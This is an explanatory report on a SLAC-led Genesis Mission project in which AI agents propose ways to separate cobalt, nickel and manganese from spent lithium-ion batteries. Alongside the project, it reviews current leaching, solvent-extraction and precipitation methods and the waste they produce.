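# The SLAC-led Genesis Mission project on AI agents for recovering metals from spent lithium-ion batteries

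## What is the SLAC battery-metals project?

The SLAC battery-metals project is a nine-month research effort in which a team of AI programs will propose ways to separate cobalt, nickel and manganese from spent lithium-ion batteries, and scientists will test the proposals in the laboratory. SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory in Menlo Park, California, leads the work, with the University of Southern California (USC) as its partner. Stanford University operates SLAC for the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE), which selected the project on 22 July 2026. SLAC and USC have since made public a plan with targets, but neither had reported results by early December 2026.

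### The announcement

The project's formal title describes a "Multi-agent AI Framework" for "Discovering Chemical Drivers of Selective Critical Metal Recovery ...". "Selective" recovery means extracting one metal while leaving the others behind. SLAC does not define "chemical drivers", but the phrase suggests that the team wants to learn which chemical conditions make a separation work, as well as find a working recipe.

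Anderson (2026) explains the practical reason for the project in SLAC's own announcement, *SLAC to lead Genesis Mission AI project to recover critical metals*. A single spent electric-vehicle battery holds tens of pounds of valuable metals, which could replace some imports. But extracting them takes large amounts of chemicals, creates a lot of waste and involves much trial and error. SLAC hopes that AI agents with specialized roles, drawing on fields as far apart as biochemistry and geology, will find better ways to extract the metals.

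The project's measurable commitments all come from one sentence that Anderson quotes from the lead researcher, Ahamed Irshad Maniyanganam. Over nine months, the two institutions plan to run several cycles of AI proposals and experiments. They aim to recover the target metals at 80 percent purity or better, and they will compare their approach with conventional methods, both for searching the literature and for recovering the metals.

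Stanford's summary gives the same figures without further detail. SLAC has not said how many cycles "several" means, which of the metals must reach the target, or whether the 80 percent is measured by mass or by number of atoms. The trade site AZoM reposted the announcement as *Multi-Agent AI Framework Targets High-Purity Recovery of Critical Transition Metals* (2026), adding the words "High-Purity", which SLAC does not use.

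### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, which the White House announced in November 2025, is a DOE-led effort to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The executive order that set it up, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), requires DOE to build a shared platform of supercomputers, scientific datasets and AI agents for researchers to use on problems of national importance.

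One of those problems is the supply of critical minerals, which the U.S. government lists as essential to the economy or national security and exposed to supply disruption. The Department of Energy (DOE) traces the designation to the Energy Act of 2020. Anderson writes that the SLAC project addresses a national challenge that DOE set out earlier in 2026. Anderson doesn't name the challenge, but the project closely matches DOE's *Securing America's Critical Minerals Supply*. In it, DOE describes a supply chain with many costly steps, from identifying a source to refining and concentrating the material it yields, and proposes using AI to link data and models across the whole chain. SLAC and USC are working on one of those steps, separation, for spent lithium-ion batteries.

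The project was among 278 that DOE chose that day, 87 of them led by national laboratories, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). SLAC is also a partner in ten others from that round. In October it won the lead on a separate Genesis project, which SLAC (2026) describes as autonomous discovery in catalysis, the study of substances that speed up chemical reactions. The October announcement uses "Super Intelligence (SI)" where Anderson had written "AI" in July. The meaning is the same, since Berkeley Lab's *Genesis Mission* page defines SI as what people commonly call artificial intelligence.

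### The team

Maniyanganam is an associate scientist at the SLAC-Stanford Battery Center. In an interview for GovCIO Media & Research's *What Battery Recycling Could Tell Us About AI's Role in Experimentation*, Maniyanganam reported having expertise in electrochemistry and battery materials, and said an unnamed collaborator was skilled in AI and theoretical modeling.

Two of the three coinvestigators also work at SLAC. Jagjit Nanda is a distinguished scientist there and executive director of the Battery Center. Frank Abild-Pedersen is a senior scientist and co-director of the SUNCAT Center for Interface Science and Catalysis, which SLAC and Stanford run together. The third, Jayakanth Ravichandran, is a professor at the USC Viterbi School of Engineering, with appointments in chemical engineering and materials science and in electrical and computer engineering. Raffio (2026), in *Multiple USC-led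 projects receive U.S. Department of Energy Genesis Mission awards*, lists Ravichandran as USC's principal investigator and USC as a subawardee, so USC's share of the money comes through SLAC.

The battery scientists know cathodes well, though much of their work has been on making and understanding new ones. The profile *Dr. Jagjit Nanda*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL, another DOE laboratory), describes his research on batteries made from abundant materials and on imaging with neutrons and X-rays. Nanda is also a coauthor of *Advanced Characterization and Data-Driven Insights into Sodium-Ion Battery Cathodes*, which Maniyanganam, Tzeng and colleagues (2026) presented at a DOE review in the week after the announcement. Sodium-ion cells are an alternative to lithium-ion ones. The methods for studying a cathode's structure may also be useful in recycling, but separating dissolved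 metals requires different expertise.

### Inside a lithium-ion battery

An electric car's battery pack contains many cells. Each cell has a positive electrode, called the cathode, and a negative electrode, called the anode, which is usually graphite. When the cell discharges, lithium ions move from the anode to the cathode through a liquid called the electrolyte, while electrons flow through an external circuit and power the car. Charging reverses both flows. A thin, porous plastic sheet called the separator keeps the electrodes from touching. Each electrode is a layer of powder that a polymer binder holds onto metal foil, normally aluminum for the cathode and copper for the anode.

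The cobalt, nickel and manganese are in the cathode powder. MarineLink's *Battery Breakthrough* (2026), an article about a different recycling method from Sandia National Laboratories, describes cathodes as expensive to make and dependent on minerals from a limited number of countries. Which metals a recycler can hope to find depends on the type:

| Cathode type | Cobalt | Nickel | Manganese |
|---|---|---|---|
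| NMC (lithium nickel manganese cobalt oxide) | yes | yes | yes |
| NCA (lithium nickel cobalt aluminum oxide) | yes | yes | no |
| LCO (lithium cobalt oxide) | yes | no | no |
| LMO (lithium manganese oxide) | no | no | yes |
| LFP (lithium iron phosphate) | no | no | no |

Anderson's "tens of pounds" cannot be true of every electric car, because the cathodes in an LFP pack contain essentially none of the three metals.

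The digits in an NMC material's name give its proportions of nickel, manganese and cobalt by number of atoms. NMC111 has equal parts, while NMC811 has eight nickel atoms for each manganese atom and each cobalt atom. Atomic weights imply that a kilogram of pure NMC111 powder contains about 200 grams of nickel, 190 of manganese and 200 of cobalt, while a kilogram of NMC811 contains about 480 grams of nickel and only about 60 each of the other two. Nickel makes up 80 percent of the three metals in NMC811 by atom count before any separation, which is one reason a purity target means little until the starting material is known.

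### Black mass

Recyclers usually shred batteries rather than take cells apart by hand, then remove most of the casing, plastic and foil. The remaining electrode powder is called black mass. It contains cathode powder and graphite from the anode, usually with some binder and fragments of aluminum and copper. If a plant shreds several kinds of battery together, the black mass also contains several kinds of cathode. Black mass is therefore a much messier feedstock (the material that enters a separation process) than fresh cathode powder.

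Materials mixed in with the cathode, such as aluminum and graphite, can hinder or help recycling. EEPower's *Aluminum Contamination Blocks Efficient Battery Recycling* describes how researchers at HKUST, a university in Hong Kong, heated cathode material with leftover graphite. The graphite let the cathode break down at a much lower temperature, and the process avoided a problem that aluminum causes.

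SLAC describes the starting material only as "complex battery waste." It has not said whether its team will start with industrial black mass, cells the team dismantles itself or a cleaner laboratory mixture, and the choice will affect how hard the task is.

According to *Investigation of new recycling strategies for spent Li-ion batteries* (Rouquette, 2025), people recycle these batteries to dispose of hazardous waste safely and to recover critical metals, including lithium, copper, cobalt, nickel and manganese. SLAC names only cobalt, nickel and manganese, and gives them as examples, so lithium may or may not be among its targets. Recyclers usually dissolve the metals and then separate them from one another in solution. The project addresses the separation step.

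### Purity and yield

Purity is the share of a product that is the target metal. Yield is the share of the target metal in the feedstock that ends up in the product. A process can do well on one and badly on the other, as two invented cases show:

- 100 g of cobalt goes in, and a 50 g product contains 40 g of it: purity 80 percent by mass, yield 40 percent.
- 100 g of cobalt goes in, and a 180 g product contains 90 g of it: purity 50 percent by mass, yield 90 percent.

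A purity figure also needs an explanation of how it was calculated. Metal is often recovered as a salt or an oxide, and chemists may then calculate purity as the target metal's share of all the metal present, leaving out the oxygen or sulfate.

Researchers who develop recycling methods commonly report both recovery efficiency and product purity. *Hydration Equilibrium-controlled Cation-Anion Coordination Competition for Precise Recovery of All Valuable Metals*, a study of spent NMC-type cathodes, reports recovery efficiencies above 94 percent and purities above 97 percent for nickel, lithium, cobalt and manganese. SLAC has announced a purity target of 80 percent but no target for recovery efficiency, so the team could meet its target with a process that fails to recover most of the metal.

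### Language models, agents and multi-agent frameworks

A large language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions, summarize papers and write computer code. An AI agent is a program, usually built on such a model, that plans steps and uses tools to work on a task. The tools might include a literature database, a chemistry simulation or a laboratory instrument, and the agent uses the result of each step to choose the next. In a multi-agent framework, several agents with different roles pass work to one another. One might search for papers, another might turn the findings into a hypothesis, and a third might look for flaws in it.

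Such systems already exist for mineral recovery. In *Agentic workflow enables the recovery of critical materials from complex feedstocks*, Ritchhart, Allec and colleagues (2026) combined AI agents with automated instruments to recover materials from produced water (the water that comes up with oil and gas) and from dissolved magnets. The team at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, another DOE laboratory, used a liquid-handling robot, a sample-handling device and two analytical instruments, according to The Northern Miner's *US deploys AI agents to speed critical minerals recovery*.

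According to GovCIO Media & Research, SLAC's AI agents will search literature and datasets and develop hypotheses, and researchers will then choose the experiments, run them and feed the results back.

### A research trial

The project is funded by a Phase I award from the Genesis Mission funding call. The Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026) defines a Phase I project as one that designs and demonstrates a research workflow that uses AI and evaluates its potential for "AI advantage", the department's term for a measurable gain from using AI. Such projects last nine months and cost between $500,000 and $750,000. If the project succeeds, it will produce a tested workflow, some laboratory samples and a comparison with conventional methods. It is not a recycling plant or a pilot for one, and SLAC has announced no tonnage, processing rate or cost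 target.

DOE's question is therefore different from whether SLAC meets its 80 percent target. The team could meet the target with a method that an ordinary literature search would have found just as fast, which would be decent chemistry but no evidence that the agents helped. The agents could also reduce the number of experiments even if the team missed the target. Maniyanganam stresses this reduction in the GovCIO interview, contrasting an older approach of "thousands of experiments" with a limited number that the agents help select.

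It is too early to expect a final result of either kind. DOE warned in its July release that selection for award negotiations does not commit it to provide funding, and SLAC has given no start date. Even if work had begun on the day of the announcement, the nine months would not end until late April 2027. In the undated GovCIO interview, Maniyanganam still speaks of the experiments in the future tense. Around the same time or later, SLAC's director, John Sarrao, also discussed the project in GovCIO Media & Research's *This National Lab is Using Multi-Agent AI to Accelerate Scientific Discovery*. The outlet's summary describes SLAC using the framework to explore more efficient recovery, but does not report any metal recovered or purity reached.

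## How are metals recovered from spent batteries today, and what makes it hard?

SLAC plans to compare its agents' proposals with conventional recovery methods, which can already dissolve nearly all the metal in a cathode. Separating the dissolved metals is harder. Recyclers must take cobalt, nickel and manganese out of the same solution one at a time, using more acid or base at nearly every step.

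### From battery to black mass

A spent battery still holds some charge, so shredding it can cause a short circuit and a fire. Recyclers commonly discharge the cells first, according to Umirzakov, Otunchi and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Cathode Loop in Lithium-Ion Battery Recycling*. One way is to soak them in salt water, and Vierunketo, Klemettinen and colleagues modeled discharge baths of sodium chloride, sodium sulfate and sodium carbonate. Some plants skip this step. The Toxco plant in Canada froze batteries to −196 °C with liquid nitrogen before shredding them, according to Davis and Demopoulos (2023), in *Hydrometallurgical recycling technologies for NMC Li-ion battery cathodes*. Redwood Materials, a recycler in Nevada, heats charged batteries without oxygen, and reactions inside the batteries supply most of the heat, according to Machala, Chen and colleagues (2025), who used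 the company's own operating data in *Life cycle comparison of industrial-scale lithium-ion battery recycling and mining supply chains*.

Black mass is hard to clean even after shredding and sorting, because the binder coats the cathode and graphite particles and sticks them to bits of foil. Recyclers can remove graphite by froth flotation, in which air bubbles carry the water-repellent graphite to the top of a tank. Umirzakov and colleagues compare results for industrial black mass from mixed batteries. Separation efficiency, where 1 is a perfect split, was 0.37 with mechanical treatment alone and 0.78 when the powder was first heated to break down the binder. But heating can also leave fluorine compounds on the cathode particles.

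Nickel typically makes up 30 to 40 percent of NMC811 black mass powder by weight and cobalt 5 to 7 percent, according to *Solvometallurgy as Alternative to Pyro- and Hydrometallurgy*. A recycler who wants the cobalt therefore has to separate it from about six times as much nickel.

### Smelting, leaching and direct recycling

Smelters recover metals by melting the battery. In a shaft furnace like the one used by the Belgian company Umicore, the cells give off their electrolyte below 300 °C, their plastics break down at about 700 °C, and the rest then melts. Copper, cobalt, nickel and some of the iron collect in an alloy, while lithium and aluminum end up in the slag, the stony waste that floats on the metal. Davis and Demopoulos list only cobalt, nickel and copper as recovered by smelting, so manganese is usually lost too. Smelting's advantage is that a furnace can take almost any mixture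 of batteries. *A Review of Direct Recycling Processes for Lithium-Ion Battery Cells* lists Umicore, Glencore in Canada and Sumitomo Metal Mining in Japan as commercial users.

After smelting, a plant still has to dissolve the alloy and separate the cobalt from the nickel.

Leaching-based recycling, or hydrometallurgy, dissolves the black mass in acid, usually below 100 °C, instead of smelting it. It can recover lithium and manganese as well as cobalt and nickel. *The importance of chemical reagents for the electric vehicle battery supply chain* (Istrate, Peiseler and Schenker, 2026) puts its share of global recycling capacity in 2023 at 90 percent. *From Waste to Resource* (2026), a review of battery recycling at RWTH Aachen University in Germany, describes current practice as mostly a combination of heat treatment and leaching. The difference is smaller than it looks because many leaching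 plants heat their feedstock first and smelters leach their alloy afterward.

Direct recycling repairs the cathode compound instead of breaking it down. Recyclers clean the spent powder, add back the lithium it has lost and heat it to restore the crystal. Umirzakov and colleagues find the case strongest for LFP, whose crystal framework survives years of use. Particles of nickel-rich NMC crack as they age, and adding lithium doesn't close the cracks. Direct recycling also needs much cleaner feedstock than leaching. A powder that is 90 percent cathode material may be good enough for leaching, because chemists can remove the rest from the solution, but in direct recycling the impurities can end up in the new cathode.

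| Route | What it recovers | What it loses or requires |
|---|---|---|
| Smelting | Cobalt, nickel and copper, as an alloy | Loses lithium and aluminum to slag, usually loses manganese, and burns the graphite |
| Leaching | Cobalt, nickel, manganese and lithium, as salts | Destroys the cathode crystal and turns acid and base into waste salt |
| Direct recycling | The cathode compound itself | Requires clean, sorted feedstock and cannot repair cracked particles by adding lithium alone |

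SLAC wants to separate individual metals, which places its project on the leaching route.

### Dissolving the cathode

The most common recipe uses sulfuric acid and hydrogen peroxide. Davis and Demopoulos give the reaction as follows, where M stands for nickel, manganese or cobalt:

2 LiMO₂ + 3 H₂SO₄ + H₂O₂ → 2 MSO₄ + Li₂SO₄ + 4 H₂O + O₂

The peroxide matters because much of the cobalt and manganese in a cathode carries a charge of +3 or +4 and binds tightly to oxygen. Peroxide supplies electrons that lower the charge to +2, and the metals then dissolve easily. *Li-ion Battery Recycling by Energy-Efficient, High-Throughput Li2SO4 Salt Splitting* (Misleh, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 30 percent of the metal in NMC111 dissolved without peroxide. With twice as much peroxide as the reaction requires, more than 95 percent of the nickel and cobalt and more than 89 percent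 of the manganese dissolved.

Figures like these are now routine. Umirzakov and colleagues collect leaching experiments in which several acids dissolved more than 95 percent of every metal, and they conclude that dissolution is not the main technical limit. They also object that laboratories often get such yields by using far more acid than the reaction needs. One experiment used about a fivefold excess of hydrochloric acid.

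By the equation above, a kilogram of NMC111 needs about 1.5 kilograms of sulfuric acid. One of the best results in the review, with at least 98.5 percent of all four metals dissolved, came from a solution with about 196 grams of acid and 33 grams of cathode powder per liter, or 5.9 kilograms of acid per kilogram of cathode. Using less liquid saves acid but can lower the yield. When another team leached 100 grams of cobalt-based cathode per liter, 99 percent of the lithium dissolved but only 70 percent of the cobalt. Umirzakov and colleagues attribute the shortfall to too little peroxide.

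### Copper, aluminum, iron and lithium

The leachate also contains copper and aluminum from the foils, and iron from steel casings or LFP cells in the mix. Plants remove much of this by adding a base such as sodium hydroxide, which raises the pH, making the solution less acidic. Each dissolved metal turns into a solid hydroxide at a different pH. Iron in its +3 form comes out first, followed by aluminum and then copper. Misleh and colleagues give pH 2 to 5 as the useful range for removing all three.

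Copper is the hardest of these impurities to separate by neutralizing the solution, because its hydroxide forms closest to the pH at which nickel and cobalt start to precipitate. The Canadian company Lithion therefore removes iron and aluminum by neutralization but precipitates copper as a sulfide. *Materials Used in Electric Vehicle Battery Housings* reports that some plants remove iron as goethite, an iron mineral. Any of these solids can carry valuable metal out of the solution, so removing impurities too aggressively reduces the yield.

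How much of an impurity is acceptable depends on the metal and on the new cathode. Umirzakov and colleagues cite tests on NMC622 in which 0.2 percent aluminum, by number of atoms, gave the best performance at high charging and discharging rates, while 5 percent disturbed the crystal and made the battery worse. Dissolved iron from LFP cells can replace the peroxide used in leaching, though the plant then has more iron to remove. In one test on industrial black mass, leaching with this iron dissolved all the cobalt and lithium, 88 percent of the nickel and 91 percent of the manganese.

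Lithium stays dissolved while the other metals come out, so plants usually recover it last, by adding sodium carbonate. By then the solution contains a lot of sodium from the added base, and this sodium tends to contaminate the lithium product. Some lithium also leaves the solution earlier, during cobalt extraction. In a test described in *Recycling and Recovery of Cathode Materials from Spent Lithium-Ion Batteries by Hydrometallurgy*, doubling the amount of organic liquid raised cobalt extraction from 60 percent to nearly 100 percent, but also raised lithium extraction from 10 percent to about 40 percent. In *Selective extraction of lithium from acidic chloride leachates of spent batteries*, Saleem, Buvik and colleagues (2026) instead use an organic mixture to extract lithium before the other three metals.

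### Why cobalt and nickel are so alike

Cobalt and nickel are neighbors in the periodic table. In an acid leachate, both form ions with a charge of +2, each surrounded by six water molecules, with radii of about 75 and 69 picometers (trillionths of a meter). Manganese ions are somewhat larger, at about 83 picometers. Size and charge largely determine how an ion behaves in water, so adding base does little to separate the metals. Davis and Demopoulos point out that the hydroxides of nickel, manganese and cobalt form under such similar conditions that they come out of solution together as a mixed solid.

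Chemists get around this with complexing agents, molecules or ions that attach to a metal. The bond depends on more than the metal ion's size and charge, including how many neighbors the ion readily accepts and in what arrangement. In a concentrated chloride solution, for example, cobalt readily forms a complex with four chloride ions, while nickel mostly stays bound to water. Dimethylglyoxime instead binds nickel, forming an insoluble solid, and *Recovery of Metals from the “Black Mass” of Waste Portable Li-Ion Batteries* lists it among the reagents for separating nickel.

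### Solvent extraction

Most leaching plants use an extractant, a complexing agent that dissolves in an organic liquid but not in water. They stir the leachate with the organic liquid, let the two settle into layers, and draw off each layer separately. The extractant carries one metal into the organic layer more readily than the others.

Chemists use two numbers to measure how well this works. The distribution ratio D of a metal is its concentration in the organic liquid divided by its concentration in the water, once the two liquids have settled. The separation factor of two metals is the ratio of their distribution ratios, D₁/D₂, and a value of 1 means the process does not separate them.

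The usual extractants are weak acids containing phosphorus. When one of them picks up a metal ion, it releases hydrogen ions into the water. A simplified version of the reaction, with HA for the extractant, which travels in pairs, is:

M²⁺ + 2 (HA)₂ ⇌ M(HA₂)₂ + 2 H⁺

It follows that D = K × [(HA)₂]² / [H⁺]², where K is a constant for each metal and the square brackets are concentrations. Raising the pH by one unit cuts the hydrogen ion concentration tenfold and so raises D a hundredfold. This happens for both metals, so the hydrogen ion concentration cancels out of the ratio D₁/D₂. In this idealized model, changing the pH therefore changes how much metal moves but not how cleanly the two metals separate, which depends on the choice of extractant.

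Davis and Demopoulos describe the trade-off between extractants. D2EHPA, the most acidic of the family, works faster and at a lower pH but separates cobalt from nickel poorly, and plants use it mainly to remove manganese. To separate cobalt and nickel, they commonly use Cyanex 272, a weaker acid with better selectivity. But *Effect of monothiophosphinic acid and phosphine sulfide impurities* explains that extractants of this kind take up cobalt and nickel only at about pH 4 to 7. Because the plant uses strong acid to dissolve the metals, it must neutralize the leftover acid before it can separate them.

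An invented example shows what one stage can do. Suppose a leachate contains 10 parts cobalt and 80 parts nickel, roughly the proportions in NMC811, and the plant mixes it with an equal volume of organic liquid. Let D be 9 for cobalt and 0.01 for nickel, a separation factor of 900. With equal volumes, the fraction of a metal that moves is D/(1 + D):

- Cobalt: 9/10 of 10 parts, or 9 parts, moves into the organic liquid.
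- Nickel: 0.01/1.01 of 80 parts, or about 0.8 parts, moves with it.

The extract is therefore about 92 percent cobalt, up from 11 percent in the feedstock. With a less selective extractant, the extract would be mostly nickel because the feedstock contains so much of it. If nickel's D were 0.9 instead of 0.01, about 38 parts of nickel would move into the extract, which would be only 19 percent cobalt.

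One of the ten parts of cobalt is still in the water, however. If the plant treats the leftover water with fresh organic liquid under the same conditions, it collects another 0.9 parts of cobalt but also almost 0.8 parts of nickel. The combined extract holds 99 percent of the cobalt, but its purity drops to 86 percent. To raise the purity, the plant can wash, or "scrub", the organic liquid with a clean water solution. Washing the first extract once, with the same values of D, would leave 8.1 parts of cobalt and less than 0.01 parts of nickel, which is about 99.9 percent pure. The plant returns the 0.9 parts of cobalt lost to the wash water to the start of the process.

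Plants therefore need many stages, some to raise the yield and others to restore the purity. Operators usually connect the tanks so that the two liquids flow in opposite directions, and the freshest organic liquid meets the water with the least cobalt left in it. In practice, D shifts from tank to tank because each transfer of metal makes the water more acidic and uses up extractant. Operators add base to hold the pH steady. At the end, they strip the metal out of the organic liquid with fresh acid and reuse the organic liquid.

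Published results are good, but they depend on the starting solution. Davis and Demopoulos report that, in one test, Cyanex 272 extracted 95 to 98 percent of the cobalt and only about 1 percent of the nickel. That solution held 13.8 grams of cobalt per liter and 0.015 grams of nickel, so there was hardly any nickel to contaminate the product. A manganese test used a solution closer to a real NMC111 leachate, with 11 to 13 grams per liter of each metal. A blend of D2EHPA and a second extractant took up 98 percent of the manganese, 4 percent of the nickel and 1 percent of the cobalt. By those figures, manganese made up about 95 percent of the extracted metal by mass.

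### Selective precipitation

Precipitation needs no organic liquid. The chemist adds a reagent that turns one dissolved metal into a solid, then filters out the solid. Ritchhart and colleagues, who automated such experiments for other feedstocks, value the method for being cheap, versatile and easy to scale up. But the solid often traps other metals as it forms and then needs further purification.

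When researchers heated lithium cobalt oxide in oxalic acid at 95 °C for two and a half hours, the lithium dissolved and the cobalt turned directly into solid cobalt oxalate. Umirzakov and colleagues give the recoveries as 98 percent for lithium and 97 percent for cobalt. The acid served as both leaching and precipitation reagent, but the feedstock contained no nickel. In a different test, on a mixture of LFP and NMC, oxalic acid dissolved 96 percent of the lithium and no detectable nickel or cobalt. Oxalic acid is evidently good at separating lithium from those two metals, but in that test it left both of them in the solid.

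Manganese is easier to single out, because it gives up electrons more readily than cobalt or nickel does in acid. Researchers at Aalto University in Finland use this in a laboratory process that Davis and Demopoulos describe. They add potassium permanganate, which turns dissolved manganese into solid manganese dioxide and leaves most of the cobalt and nickel in solution:

3 Mn²⁺ + 2 MnO₄⁻ + 2 H₂O → 5 MnO₂ + 4 H⁺

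Two of every five manganese atoms in the product come from the reagent, not the battery, so anyone calculating a yield for this step has to subtract them.

### The final salt, and whether to separate at all

After separation, a plant typically evaporates or cools each solution until a salt crystallizes, usually nickel sulfate or cobalt sulfate. Although separating the metals takes a great deal of effort, cathode makers then mix them together again. They dissolve the sulfates, combine them in the proportions they want and add base to form a mixed hydroxide, the precursor of a new cathode.

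Some recyclers skip the separation. Redwood Materials, for example, makes a mixed nickel-cobalt sulfate. Machala and colleagues calculate that its process uses 72 percent less energy than one that makes separate salts, and they attribute the saving to skipping the separation. But they compare operating data from Redwood's plant, which includes the heating step, with a model of a different process that has no heating step, so part of the gap may have other causes.

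Misleh and colleagues also kept the metals together, precipitating nickel, manganese and cobalt from NMC111 as one hydroxide. They found it at least 99.1 percent pure by mass, counting all three metals as the product. Nickel alone would make up about one-third of the powder's metal content.

A mixed product is most useful to a buyer who wants the same proportions of metals. To turn recycled NMC111 into NMC811 without separating anything, a cathode maker would have to add seven atoms of new nickel for each atom of recycled nickel. Recyclers use the extra stages to make separate salts, which can go into any cathode or to buyers outside the battery industry.

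### Yields in laboratories and plants

Recovery figures for operating plants are fewer and harder to check than laboratory results. Davis and Demopoulos estimate that Umicore's process recovers about 70 percent of the metals. For Brunp, the recycling arm of the Chinese battery maker CATL, they cite a claim of 99.3 percent for nickel, cobalt and manganese but call it difficult to verify. The figure for the Canadian company Li-Cycle, above 95 percent, comes from its patent. *Materials Used in Electric Vehicle Battery Housings* reports recovery of up to 95 percent at plants in Sweden and Finland. European Union law will require recyclers to recover 90 percent of the cobalt and nickel by the end of 2027 and 95 percent by the end of 2031, but it sets no such target for manganese.

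A high yield does not guarantee a usable product. Umirzakov and colleagues complain that studies reporting recoveries above 95 percent rarely show that the material is good enough for batteries. In the strongest exception they found, a team made new NMC111 from recycled metal and tested it in cells with the help of a battery manufacturer. The cells lasted 4,200 charging cycles before falling to 80 percent of their capacity, 33 percent longer than cells with a commercial cathode. Conventional chemistry can already return spent cathodes to full battery quality, so a new method has to compete on cost, chemical use or waste.

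### How much acid, base and waste?

The evidence supports what Anderson writes about heavy chemical use and waste, although the amounts vary considerably. Istrate and colleagues cite 4 to 6 kilograms of sulfuric acid per kilogram of battery cell treated. Their own model implies a lower total of about 2 to 4 kilograms of all reagents per kilogram of cell, based on the roughly 9 to 13 kilograms per kilowatt-hour of battery needed to make NMC and NCA cells from recycled metal.

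Istrate and colleagues find that cells made from recycled metal need 55 to 59 percent less reagent than cells made from mined metal, assuming high recovery rates. But sodium hydroxide use increases by 12 to 63 percent. For LFP cells, however, recycling nearly doubles reagent use and recovers only lithium in this model.

Most of the waste is sodium sulfate, the salt that forms when sodium hydroxide neutralizes sulfuric acid. Misleh and colleagues quote an industry estimate of 1.5 metric tons of it for every ton of battery-grade precursor. The last step alone would account for about that much, since using sodium hydroxide to convert dissolved metal sulfates into hydroxide produces about 1.55 tons of sodium sulfate per ton of hydroxide. If all the acid in the leaching equation ends up as sodium sulfate, the total is about 2.3 tons, not counting any excess acid or the acid used to strip metal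 from the organic liquid.

Sodium sulfate is not very toxic, but *Bipolar Membrane Electrodialysis for Sulfate Recycling in the Metallurgical Industries* explains that large amounts make rivers and lakes saltier and can harm freshwater life. Industrial plants can crystallize it and sell some, or convert it to calcium sulfate with lime, according to *Application of Two-Compartment Bipolar Membrane Electrodialysis for Treatment of Waste Na2SO4 Solution*. But in *Sodium sulfate in the Li-ion battery industry*, Tatad, Tassel and Olchowka (2026) find that conventional uses for it are limited. It also comes from lithium ore processing and the production of new NMC precursors, they report. Idaho National Laboratory (INL) describes it as unavoidable in either purifying the leachate or making the precursor.

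AI agents might find conditions that need less excess acid or fewer extraction stages, and the laboratory experiments above used much more acid than the reaction needs. But dissolving a kilogram of NMC111 in sulfuric acid takes at least about 1.5 kilograms of acid, whatever the temperature, pH or extractant, unless something else supplies the acidity.

One possible approach, from Misleh and colleagues, uses electricity to split the leftover lithium sulfate solution back into acid and base for reuse. The process recovered more than 90 percent of the valuable metals and left no salt waste. Based on their figures, regenerating the acid and base would take roughly 1 to 3 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of cathode. So far they have only run a one-square-centimeter electrical cell, and they tested the chemistry on purchased cathode powder instead of black mass.

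Electricity can be a larger environmental burden than chemicals. At Redwood's plant, it accounted for at least 70 percent of both energy use and greenhouse gas emissions. The bases that precipitate the metals contributed about 8 to 20 percent of the various environmental impacts, and hydrogen peroxide contributed 11 to 20 percent where the plant used it.

### How much trial and error?

Anderson's other complaint, about extensive trial and error, is harder to test. It applies to developing a process for a new feedstock, not to the daily running of a plant, which follows a fixed recipe. GovCIO Media & Research gives the example of solvent extraction, where researchers have to find a combination of chemicals and conditions that works. Davis and Demopoulos list the main settings as contact time, pH, the ratio of water to organic liquid, and extractant concentration. Testing every combination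 of five extractants, five pH values, four concentrations, three ratios and three contact times would take 900 experiments for one feedstock.

Few chemists would run all 900, because they can rule out most combinations in advance. Nickel refiners have used the same family of extractants for years, and published curves show how much of each metal an extractant takes up at a given pH. Neither Anderson nor the reviews give the number of experiments a typical project needs, so the size of the problem SLAC hopes to reduce is unknown.

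Theory helps less with precipitation. Ritchhart and colleagues write that current physics-based models cannot predict what a solid will contain when it forms from a complex mixture, so someone has to make the solid and measure it. Black mass is such a mixture, and its composition changes with every delivery of batteries.

Published recovery figures are also not always reliable. Umirzakov and colleagues found a review that, for the same malic acid experiment, reports recovery of 93 percent of the cobalt and 94 percent of the lithium in its text, but 90 and 100 percent in its table. For another experiment, with hydrochloric acid, two sources disagree on both the recoveries and the amount of powder per liter. They advise checking any important number in the original study, which applies to AI agents that search the literature as well as to chemists.

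## What will the AI agents do, and what will people do?

The AI agents will propose ways to separate the metals, and researchers will do the laboratory work. The team has not said how the agents will search for these methods, whether they will run chemical calculations, or how they will rank possible experiments.

### The announced cycle

The fullest account comes from GovCIO Media & Research, which interviewed Maniyanganam and Steve Eglash, the director of SLAC's Applied Energy Division. The cycle has four steps:

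1. Agents with different roles search scientific papers and datasets.
2. Agents use what they find to form hypotheses about how to separate the metals.
3. Researchers choose experiments and run them.
4. Researchers give the results to the agents, which revise their recommendations, and the cycle starts again.

Maniyanganam told GovCIO that the researchers will conduct the experiments, so the announced design is not a fully autonomous laboratory. Anderson's announcement is less clear about this third step and could be read as saying that the agents do the testing.

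Maniyanganam also said researchers will run only a limited number of experiments "because other experiments were done by the AI agent." Since people will do the physical work, this presumably means the agents will rule out some options through simulation or by reasoning from published results. That could save a lot of laboratory time, but the agents' results would be predictions, so they might rule out some options that would have worked.

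Other projects give AI more direct access to the laboratory. In one project listed on Berkeley Lab's *Genesis Mission Projects* page, a team of agents will propose hypotheses about materials and test them in a robotic laboratory. SLAC's catalysis project, announced in October, will connect AI reasoning directly with experiments. CICERO, the mineral-recovery system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), is in between, and PNNL (2026) calls it semi-autonomous.

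Relying on people limits the pace. If "several" cycles means four, each one has about ten weeks for the search, the tests and the chemical analysis. Relying on people also makes the agents' contribution harder to measure. If chemists reject nine weak proposals and test the tenth, a good result is partly due to their judgment, so a fair comparison would need a record of the rejected proposals.

### The American Science Cloud

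GovCIO names one source of data for the agents, the American Science Cloud. According to its website, this DOE platform connects data, AI models and computing across the national laboratories. SLAC helps run it, and Stanford's *How SLAC is powering America's AI science transformation* describes SLAC's shared data facility as a key partner.

An agent looking for datasets in the American Science Cloud would probably start with its catalog. The cloud's *Data Catalog* describes a "catalog of catalogs" that lists datasets, their locations and how to access them. Early users can search it through an AI agent or with their own software. Neither SLAC nor *Data Catalog* names any datasets on battery recycling, so it is unclear how much the agents will find there.

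The platform's managers want its data to be "AI-ready". American Science Cloud's *Webinar Q&A* defines this as cleaned, validated and machine-readable, with enough accompanying information to train a model. Much of the published work on battery recycling, with its conflicting yield figures, does not meet that standard.

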